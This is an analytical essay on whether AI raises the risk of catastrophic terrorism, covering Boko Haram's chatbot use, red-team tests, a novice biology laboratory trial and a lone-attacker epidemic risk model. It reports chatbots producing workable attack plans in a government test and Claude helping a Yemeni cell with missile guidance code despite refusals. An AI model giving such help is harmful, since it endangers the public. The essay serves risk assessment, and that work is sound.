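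Byman and Subrahmanian worry more about attackers who have no supporters to lose, such as cults and the people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who hate society in general and want it to collapse. These are the closest real examples of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The extremists have the motive, but many of them act alone or in small online networks, and they usually have far less money and far fewer staff than Aum had.

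Violent groups prefer simple weapons partly because they lack the skill to use complicated ones and expect to fail with them. Better advice could change that expectation. A former fighter from Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria, told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

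Policing's contribution is hard to measure. The police did little to hinder Aum until its last weeks, and American intelligence failed to stop the September 11 attacks. But plots abandoned early for fear of arrest leave little trace, so the record probably understates what policing achieves.

### If AI removed only the lack of skill

If AI gave every attacker expert skill and changed nothing else, the result would depend on which of these barriers has mattered most in preventing a catastrophe so far.

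| Main barrier so far | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Lack of skill | Far more attempts would succeed |
| Few attempts | Each attempt would be more dangerous, but successes would stay rare while few people tried |
| Motives | Groups with supporters would change little; cults and nihilists would become more dangerous |
| Preference for reliable weapons | Little would change until someone showed that a new weapon worked, and then others would copy it |
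| Poor organisation | Large projects would still fail; individuals and small cells would gain most |
| Policing | The police would stop many attackers, but more would get through if more began |

A simple calculation shows why the other barriers don't cancel the effect of skill. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the attackers have the skill, keep the project organised and avoid the police:

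chance of success = chance of having the skill × chance of staying organised × chance of avoiding the police

If these chances are 1%, 20% and 50%, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI raised the chance of having the skill from 1% to 100%, one in ten would succeed, a hundredfold increase that doesn't depend on the other two chances. But if attackers already had a 50% chance of having the skill, AI could at most double their success rate this way.

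The other barriers and the number of attempts still determine how often a catastrophe happens. With one serious attempt every 20 years, the hundredfold increase would raise the rate from one catastrophe every 20,000 years to one every 200. We can't tell from the historical record which set of numbers is right, because under nearly all of them we would expect to have seen no catastrophe so far.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) also breaks the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. It argues that if wars outside the great powers became more common and AI capabilities spread through them, a higher success rate would be likely, while more attempts or worse attacks would be less certain. These are expert judgements, but they fit the history of such attempts, since we know more about why they fail than about why people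 make them.

### Are terrorist groups trying to succeed?

In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that most terrorist groups are seriously pursuing their stated aims. Branwen argues that a group that wanted political results would drop tactics that don't work and disband once it had won, but terrorist groups often do neither. The political scientist Max Abrahms, whose research Branwen draws on, examined 28 groups and found that they had achieved about 7% of their political objectives. People seem to join largely for friendship and belonging, which a group can provide even if it never achieves its political aims.

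Branwen adds that a few determined people with ordinary weapons could cause far more fear and damage than most groups manage, yet hardly anyone does. If he is right, skill and equipment aren't the main limits, and giving these groups better AI would change less than many people fear.

This explains typical groups well, but it is less reassuring about exceptional ones. A group can also kill many people without changing a government's policy. The September 11 attacks did not achieve al-Qaeda's political aims, but they killed almost 3,000 people. If typical groups are hardly trying, their record doesn't show what a group that was trying could do.

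### What could a competent group do with ordinary weapons?

The September 11 attacks took 19 hijackers. A hundred such attacks would kill about 300,000 people. If each needed as many people and as much money as September 11, they would take 1,900 attackers and $40 million to $50 million. Aum spent more than that, so money would not be the obstacle.

Keeping a plan secret would be harder for a larger group. Suppose that each attacker has a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving the plan away, by talking to the police or by making a careless mistake. A plot with 19 people would stay secret 98% of the time, one with 190 people 83% of the time, and one with 1,900 people only 15% of the time. If AI let the largest group do the same work with half as many people, its chance of staying secret would rise to 39%. Ten attacks by 19 people each would be enough for a catastrophe, with about 30,000 deaths, and on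 these assumptions the need for secrecy alone would not rule them out.

Splitting the attackers into separate cells would limit the damage from one leak, but the cells would have to strike at nearly the same time, because this kind of surprise works only briefly. On September 11, passengers on the fourth plane learned by telephone what had happened to the other planes and fought back little more than an hour after the first plane hit its target. A group that attacked once a month would face locked cockpit doors, alert passengers and a worldwide manhunt from the second attack onwards.

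Conflicts fought with ordinary weapons have killed this many people where a group could fight openly for years. The United Nations Development Programme estimated in 2021 that the conflict with Boko Haram had killed nearly 350,000 people by the end of 2020. About 35,000 of them died in the violence, and most of the rest died of hunger, disease and the collapse of services. But the estimate includes people killed by every side, and unlike a small group hiding from the police, Boko Haram had thousands of fighters and controlled territory.

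Better knowledge makes ordinary attacks deadlier. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense, the defence analyst Ryan Brobst compares pairs of attacks. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, while the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with. He therefore wants AI companies to take conventional weapons as seriously as biological and nuclear ones.

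Brobst may well be right about where AI will cause the most deaths in the next few years. But it would take about 60 attacks as deadly as the Oklahoma City bombing to kill 10,000 people. AI that made ordinary attacks more effective could therefore greatly increase yearly deaths from terrorism without causing a catastrophe.

### How large could the next record be?

The largest attack so far is a poor guide to the largest one possible. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, estimated how steep the power law in attack sizes is. For the more severe attacks, it is roughly

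chance that an attack kills at least x people ∝ 1 ÷ x^1.4

An attack that kills ten times as many people is therefore about 25 times as rare. This decline is slow enough that a new record for deaths from terrorism can be several times the old one. Human height falls off much faster, so nobody is twice as tall as the average person. September 11 killed nearly six times as many people as any earlier attack in the data, and under this formula about one new record in twelve would beat the old one by at least that ratio.

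The same formula gives the likely size of an attack that broke the record of about 3,000 deaths:

| Deaths | Chance that a record-breaking attack would kill at least this many |
|---|---|
| 6,000 | 38% |
| 10,000 | 19% |
| 30,000 | 4% |
| 300,000 | 0.2% |

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) uses data on 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007 to estimate the chance of at least one attack as large as September 11 in that period at between 11% and 35%. September 11 was therefore unlikely, but it doesn't need a special explanation. If the same pattern and rates held, an attack with 30,000 deaths would happen about once every 2,000 to 9,000 years.

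That last figure comes from extending the curve far beyond any data. It may be too pessimistic, because bombs and hijacked aircraft can kill only people nearby, so the curve may drop sharply somewhere above 3,000 deaths. It may also be far too optimistic if a new kind of weapon becomes available, since none of the attacks in the data involved a disease that spread from person to person.

### What have violent groups done with AI?

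So far, violent groups have mostly used AI for things they were already doing. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* (2026) describes the most detailed evidence, which comes from Juelich's 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram. They said both main factions had set up special units to put commanders' questions to chatbots. Foreign jihadists trained them between 2023 and 2025, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Former members said AI helped them use captured weapons, make bigger bombs and review attacks. One recalled that the group had lost 60 of the 200 fighters it sent on an attack, and then learned with AI's help that it was sometimes better to send 20.

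Violent groups that use AI have not always had good results. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could cross trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

Juelich didn't measure how much AI helped the group, and she doesn't claim that it made possible any attack the group couldn't have carried out otherwise. Her evidence is what former members remembered in interviews, and she had no comparison group. Commanders who had just lost 60 of 200 fighters might have decided to send fewer next time without asking a chatbot. The interviews are much better evidence of how widely the group used AI than of how much it benefited.

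Juelich concludes that governments and companies have seriously underestimated how much terrorists use AI. Byman and Subrahmanian expect the effects to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". They expect the largest changes in propaganda, recruitment and fraud, and a modest rise in the competence of less able attackers. Boko Haram's use of AI is consistent with both views. The group adopted AI quickly and systematically but still used it in conventional ways, although some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons.

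Individual attackers use chatbots too. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. The man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas in January 2025 had used ChatGPT to prepare, and he was the only person who died. As chatbots become as common as search engines, they will turn up in more plots whether or not they change what attackers can do.

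Several organisations have tested whether chatbots would help a would-be attacker. In a test by the US Government Accountability Office, reported in November, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced workable plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). Tech Against Terrorism, a monitoring group, sent more than 2,300 requests to 27 models and judged 32% of the answers usable, the German broadcaster DW reported. These tests show that the companies' safeguards are unreliable, but not whether chatbots help an attacker more than a search engine would, because nobody made that comparison.

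Anthropic can see what its own users ask for, so its evidence doesn't depend on what attackers choose to tell researchers. Its report covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In the most striking weapons case, a cell in northern Yemen used Claude in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. The cell gave several copies of the model different jobs, such as writing code, checking it and doing research. Claude refused many of the requests but not all of them. The cell test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude to explain the failure.

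Here AI clearly replaced skilled staff. But the cell was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, so the cell is at or beyond the upper limit of what counts as a limited actor. Across its weapons-development cases, Anthropic found that the users already had the relevant hardware and knew how to work with it. AI saved them labour, but there is no sign that it enabled beginners to do missile engineering.

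Anthropic also describes five biological cases, including work on making viruses more dangerous. The people involved were working scientists, some with state support, and the company doesn't claim that any of them meant to cause harm. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. These scientists have little in common with the lone novice in most discussions of AI and biological weapons, although a report on the most notable cases would be less likely to include a novice's failed attempts.

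The public record also lags behind the technology. Apart from one case of illicit model copying, none of the misuse in Anthropic's report involved the company's strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos. Most of what Juelich's interviewees described involved chatbots that are now one to three years old. The record is therefore weak evidence of what the same people could do with the best models of late 2026.

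In the Harvard-based Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors imagine that a major attack has already happened and ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. They end with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions. The predictions concern a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, whereas the terrorist uses of AI recorded so far involve guns, bombs and battlefield tactics. More cases like Boko Haram's would therefore not show that such an attack was getting closer.

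## Does AI help untrained people with the hard steps of a biological attack?

Most research on how people with few resources could use AI to cause a catastrophe is about biology, mainly because a disease spreads by itself, so a small group would need to succeed only once. The knowledge behind a biological attack is also hard to restrict, because doctors and vaccine researchers use much of it and universities teach it to many thousands of students a year.

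An attacker would need to know what to do, have hands-on skill, and plan well. Hands-on skill matters because living material often doesn't behave as described in the instructions. Planning well means choosing an approach that could work from many that only sound plausible, and noticing early when it isn't working. A chatbot helps with knowledge, but researchers disagree about how much it helps with skill and planning.

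The first studies tested planning on paper. In 2024, OpenAI and the American research institute RAND separately asked people to plan a biological attack, some using the internet alone and others using a chatbot as well. OpenAI's study had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates. The chatbot made no statistically significant difference in either study. But those models were far weaker than today's, and graders can only guess whether a written plan would work in a laboratory.

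Models soon scored too well on tests of their own knowledge for the results to offer much reassurance. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on practical questions about their own specialities. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it on a similar test within a year. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions are no longer useful for assessing new models, and that recent gains are mostly on the hardest questions. These results don't establish whether a beginner using the same models could do the work.

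### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of the 153, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

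Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers taught them safety but no biology, and showed them how to use chatbots before randomly assigning them to groups. Participants were told what to produce, but they had to find a method and pick the right materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI. The AI group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen ordinary users' biology questions.

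Together, the tasks imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task, and Hong and colleagues give the combined result:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
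| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extra) | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The last row is the main result, and it corresponds to four people with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference there or on any single task. But the AI group tended to get further before failing. It was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and it grew cells about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group grew the cells, against 63% of the internet group. That difference is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence because excluding dropouts can make the two groups less comparable.

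Few people succeeded at any of the harder tasks, so Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show a beginner what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument.

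### What can nine successes show?

The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Experts and forecasters had also expected a larger effect. With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it would have had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance if AI had tripled them.

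The finding of "no significant difference" therefore rules out few possible ratios between the success rates, but it is more informative about the difference in percentage points. By a standard calculation from the nine successes, AI could have lowered the share of people who completed the core tasks by up to 10 points or raised it by up to 7. Righetti's alarm level, a rise of ten points among science graduates, is just outside that range, so the trial is fairly good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 had not reached it, at least for beginners with eight weeks to work. Even if the pooled estimate of 1.4 is right, AI would add less than three points to a success rate of 6.6%.

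The trial also measured how well people do without AI, which researchers had disagreed about. Five people with almost no experience, 6.6% of the internet-only group, completed all three core tasks in 156 hours of laboratory time. Successes seem to have been concentrated in a few able people. Only about 2% of the group would have completed all three tasks if success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus. An attack needs one capable person, so the average novice may be the wrong person to study.

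Real attackers would have a harder job than the trial's participants in some ways. They would have to find the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together themselves. The trial's organisers kept the tasks separate and simplified some of them. Active Site says the trial's virus is also easier to make than influenza.

Their job would be easier in other ways. They could take years, study at home (the trial's rules forbade this) and ask other people for help. They could also get better at using AI. Righetti points out that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could analyse photographs of failed experiments. But Hong and colleagues found that people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have helped much.

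### Why did novices do so much better at a computer?

AI of the same generation appeared to help far more in a study without laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments eight sets of problems to solve at a computer. Some took up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). People with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so their scores may understate what they could do.

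The two studies asked people to do different things, which may explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.4. Better models can't explain it, because both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Chance probably doesn't explain it either, since the two intervals don't overlap, although they nearly do.

When a task at a computer only requires an answer, a model can supply it and the person only has to pass it on. The models often scored higher alone than novices using them did, so some novices must have rejected or spoiled good answers. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the advice, and may not find out for days that something went wrong.

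Experts wrote the test questions and included the relevant details in the correct technical terms. A novice whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, work out which details matter and describe them. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners often can't do this, or can't tell when the AI's reply is wrong. If so, these tests show how much AI could help an expert but overstate how much it helps anyone else.

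The figure of 4.16 also makes the improvement sound larger than it was. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post critical of the study, gives the accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it, a gain of 12 points that still left most answers wrong. The sample was small. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who could program, did the longer computing tasks.

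The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar ratio for written instructions in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory, so the result is stronger evidence than a grader's opinion of a document. AISI also found that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That alone is little evidence of uplift, since five people in the Active Site trial succeeded at hard tasks without AI.

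### Bad advice or lack of skill?

The Active Site trial seemed at first to show that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Before assembling DNA in the laboratory, participants had to choose suitable pieces and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group asked for the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. This suggested that most of them knew what to do but couldn't do it.

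Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this against the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Their team came from RAND and SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Many people asked for several options that happened to include the right one, then used a wrong one. Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for any materials, 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and 29 of those 33 also used a suitable method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

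The models had often given bad advice at this step, although it involved no laboratory work and should have suited them. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions much better. The second improvement may matter more to novices, who often word their questions badly.

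A rough calculation estimates what better advice at this one step could have achieved. If all 60 people had made a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. If the share completing all three core tasks had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 5.2% to about 11%, roughly four points above the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well were probably better at the rest of the work too. Correcting this error alone would therefore not have raised the result to Righetti's alarm level.

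Newer models may help with other steps too, so Rodriguez and colleagues are right to expect that a new trial could find more uplift. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable choice still failed, and most people never produced the virus, so better advice will not remove all of the difficulty. The reanalysis also doesn't establish how many people in the internet group chose well. Fourteen people in that group assembled the DNA without any AI, so the models' bad advice didn't make its users do much worse than the internet group.

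Trials like this are always out of date by the time they are published. Righetti says this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that companies released four leading models while it ran. He proposes a new trial about every six months, with cheaper tests in between. The cheaper tests are becoming more realistic. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a set of 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. Older tests mostly leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that are part of everyday laboratory work. A model that could interpret those reliably would give a novice some of the help that the Active Site participants lacked.

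### How much skill can people learn only by doing?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a historian of weapons programmes, makes the best-known case that good instructions are not enough. In her account, the necessary skills belong to teams as much as to individuals, and people lose them when the team breaks up. One Soviet plant needed years to reproduce a weapon that another had already made, even with the written procedures and help from experienced staff. On this view, a chatbot gives attackers more of the text they could already get.

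Scientists at SecureBio disagree. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that people use the term for skills of very different difficulty. They and their co-authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, and they estimate how long each kind of skill takes to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
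| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they say the simplest way to cause harm with biology needs only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. About 7,500 students a year, including some in high school, enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living things.

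The Active Site trial provides evidence for both sides. Growing cells depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, and the organisers expected it to be hard, but 55% of the internet group taught themselves to do it within eight weeks. This result supports Jia and colleagues. However, fewer than one person in five succeeded at any of the later tasks, even though they had all the equipment and no need to hide.

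Much of the disagreement is about what an attacker would have to do. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied programmes that tried to make weapons in large quantities, and sometimes to develop new ones. Jia and colleagues consider a much smaller project. Whose evidence is more relevant depends on whether a catastrophe requires something like a state programme or only a small project. This is difficult to settle in public, because anyone who proved that an easy route exists would have to describe it.

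Both positions also imply that AI adds little to basic laboratory skill. If people can learn it from videos in a few weeks, they hardly need AI, and if they can learn it only beside an expert, text from a chatbot won't replace the expert. AI could help most with the steps in the middle of the table, recognising failures and adapting procedures. A beginner without a mentor gets stuck at these steps, and a model that could interpret photographs and results correctly might do part of the mentor's job.

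If Jia and colleagues are right, hundreds of thousands of people already have the necessary skill, and the lack of attacks must be mostly due to something other than skill, such as motive or planning. Today's risk would then be higher than many people assume, but AI would add less to it.

### Do trained biologists gain more?

Trained biologists already have basic laboratory skills, so AI could help them mainly with planning and with specialities outside their own. Anthropic tested this before giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and published the results in the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recreating a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

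Biologists using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average and did significantly better than people using only the internet. Nobody produced a complete procedure, and the best attempt still had two critical errors. The model alone averaged 4.0 critical errors, so the biologists added little.

The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and six using only the internet. Chance or differences between the trials seem to have affected the scores. Users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, compared with 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5, who could spread their 16 hours over an extra day. All the procedures would have failed as written, although a trained biologist would probably notice and correct some errors in the lab. Anthropic also says that even a perfect procedure would be difficult for experts to carry out.

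In a separate exercise, more than a dozen specialists worked with Mythos Preview and rated its help on a scale from 0 to 4. The median score was 2, which stood for saving meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. Several said it helped most on subjects they knew least about, but one of them warned that people may get that impression because they don't notice mistakes outside their own field.

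Anthropic's later tests point to the same problem. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, reports that the model presented guesses as figures and got scale wrong by a factor of ten or more. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Anthropic's science fellows, who are less specialised than its expert testers, produced plans that graders rated only marginally feasible. If this pattern holds, AI gives its most dangerous help to people who already know a good deal.

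A defensive exercise suggests that AI may help biologists work outside their specialty. Anthropic and a partner organisation paired biologists with experts in using AI and asked the teams to design protection against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and three had only general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said they could not have done the task without the AI model.

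This evidence is limited to five teams and a plan on paper. But if AI lets general biologists do a specialist's planning, the number of people able to carry out an attack could rise from the few experts in a particular field towards Righetti's figure of 150,000 people with relevant doctorates. Those people already have the hands-on skill that the Active Site novices lacked.

By November the models were saving people more time, but the plans people made with them were still poor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his review of its system card. Graders thought the work teams did with the model would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably not a sudden leap, but he doubts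 that these tests would reveal one in advance.

### Which danger levels have the models reached?

Companies use this evidence to rate their models. OpenAI rated its November 2026 models High for biology. Anthropic's equivalent threshold, CB-1, covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. A higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

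As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1. In discussing Mythos 5.1, the company says it is difficult to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. The rating means the company can't rule out such help. That is compatible with the weak effect in the Active Site trial, which tested models from a year earlier.

Anthropic has found it harder to judge whether models reach the CB-2 threshold. Under its April definition, a model did so if it could significantly help attackers, such as a moderately resourced team with experts, cause far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read literally, this definition already covered many models, because they make any scientific team more productive. In June it judged Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without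 safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic then changed the definition, as *Anthropic's Risk Report (2026)* recorded in August. A model now reaches CB-2 only if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. The new definition is clearer, and Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the old one. But the new definition is also harder to meet, and Anthropic adopted it soon after a model came close to meeting the old one. So Anthropic's decision in September to place Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 was less reassuring than the same decision would have been in April.

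The September decision also relied on few experts. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence, pointed out that fewer than ten may have taken part in the tests, and that only three assessed help with chemical weapons. Two of those three compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0 out of 4.

OpenAI has started testing whether models can do more original science. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results to see whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. In another, models have to invent new methods in computational biology. Both tests concern how far AI could extend what the most capable people can do.

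For most people with few resources, the lower thresholds matter more, but they no longer provide much information. Once a company treats its models as having reached CB-1 or High, the next model gets the same rating whether it helps novices slightly more or ten times as much. A new laboratory trial could distinguish between those two cases. *Anthropic's Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026)* explains that the public gets the version with strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply for the other.

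## How likely is an epidemic started by a lone attacker?

A laboratory trial can measure how many more people manage to make a virus when AI helps them, but not how many more epidemics would follow. The number of epidemics also depends on how many people have the means, how many of them want to cause an epidemic, how many would avoid being caught, and how often a released virus would spread. Righetti estimated all of these for people acting alone or in groups of up to five. He puts the chance that such attackers cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people at about 0.15% a year. If AI became good at coaching people through both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the chance would rise to about 1.0% a year and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

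### The six numbers

The model is a single multiplication:

expected deaths per year = people with enough money × share able to make a virus × share who overcome the practical obstacles × share who try in a year × chance that the outbreak takes off × deaths if it does

Righetti does this separately for biologists with doctorates, for science graduates and for everyone else who could afford the equipment. In the table below, figures after an arrow are for the AI scenario.

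| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a good laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Able people | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
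| Chance that an attack takes off | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly risk of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.23% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

The bottom row adds up to 0.16% without AI and 1.13% with it. Righetti's totals are slightly lower, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because he varied the inputs across 100,000 simulations and reported the median.

In his summary tables, Righetti labels the row on practical obstacles as the share of people who would be "caught or stopped". That label must be a mistake, since in his chapter on this input he calls the same figures a success rate and explains that it is higher for biologists because they are better placed to overcome the obstacles. If the label were right, about 300,000 people could carry out an attack today, but Righetti reports 89,000. Treating the figures as the share who overcome the obstacles gives about 120,000, which is much closer.

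### Where the numbers come from

The counts of people are among the most certain inputs because they start from American degree records. The share of people who could make a virus is much less certain. No public trial had tested this when Righetti made his estimates, and the experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to copy a virus outside their speciality, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources.

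A lone attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how long they keep trying. Righetti estimates that of the people who put a month into such a project, 32% would last three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. The experts he surveyed thought a science graduate had a 0.8% chance of success after three months and 7% after a year. From these figures, he calculates that 63% of the graduates' successes would come from the few who kept going for at least a year. AI that helped only the most persistent people would therefore create few new attackers. To create many, it would have to help beginners succeed within about three to six months.

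For the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at how often other difficult crimes succeed. By the counts he uses, only two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured the president, but 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. He then raised his estimate, because anyone capable of the laboratory work is probably better than average at the rest. (His text gives the adjusted figure for novices as 50%, while his table has 26%. Using 50% would raise the baseline risk only from 0.16% to 0.20%.)

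The weakest input is the share of people who would try to start an epidemic. Righetti found about two cases in thirty years that resembled a science graduate trying to start one, which he converts to 0.01 attempts per million people a year. Americans try to kill their president at about ten times that rate. Some of the experts he surveyed gave figures thousands of times higher than his, and he suspects they misread the question.

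We can roughly check the rates Righetti chose against past cases. His multiplication assumes that people who would fail try as often as people who would succeed. If so, about 2.6 people a year spend at least a month trying to make such a virus, or about 80 people in thirty years. But a database he uses has 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind between 1993 and 2024. Either the public record misses most attempts, or the rates are too high. Righetti thinks the record misses a lot. Some specialists told him that for one well-known poison, the true number of people who intend to use it is more than 30 times the official figure.

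Righetti's 20% chance that an attack causes an epidemic combines three estimates: a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause one, a 50% chance that the attacker picks a suitable design, and an 80% chance that the virus then spreads. (The product is 16%, which he rounds up.) The 40% is uncertainty about a fact that is the same for every attacker, so the risk from known viruses is either close to zero or 2.5 times Righetti's average. The people he surveyed split into two camps on whether any known design could cause an epidemic, so perhaps few of them think the risk is close to that average.

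The final input, 2.5 million deaths, comes from natural epidemics. A few enormous epidemics account for much of that figure. The historical averages Righetti compares mostly lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but they fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

### Who accounts for the risk?

Without AI, trained biologists make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but account for 74% of the risk. They are 20 times as likely as science graduates to be able to make a virus, and Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try.

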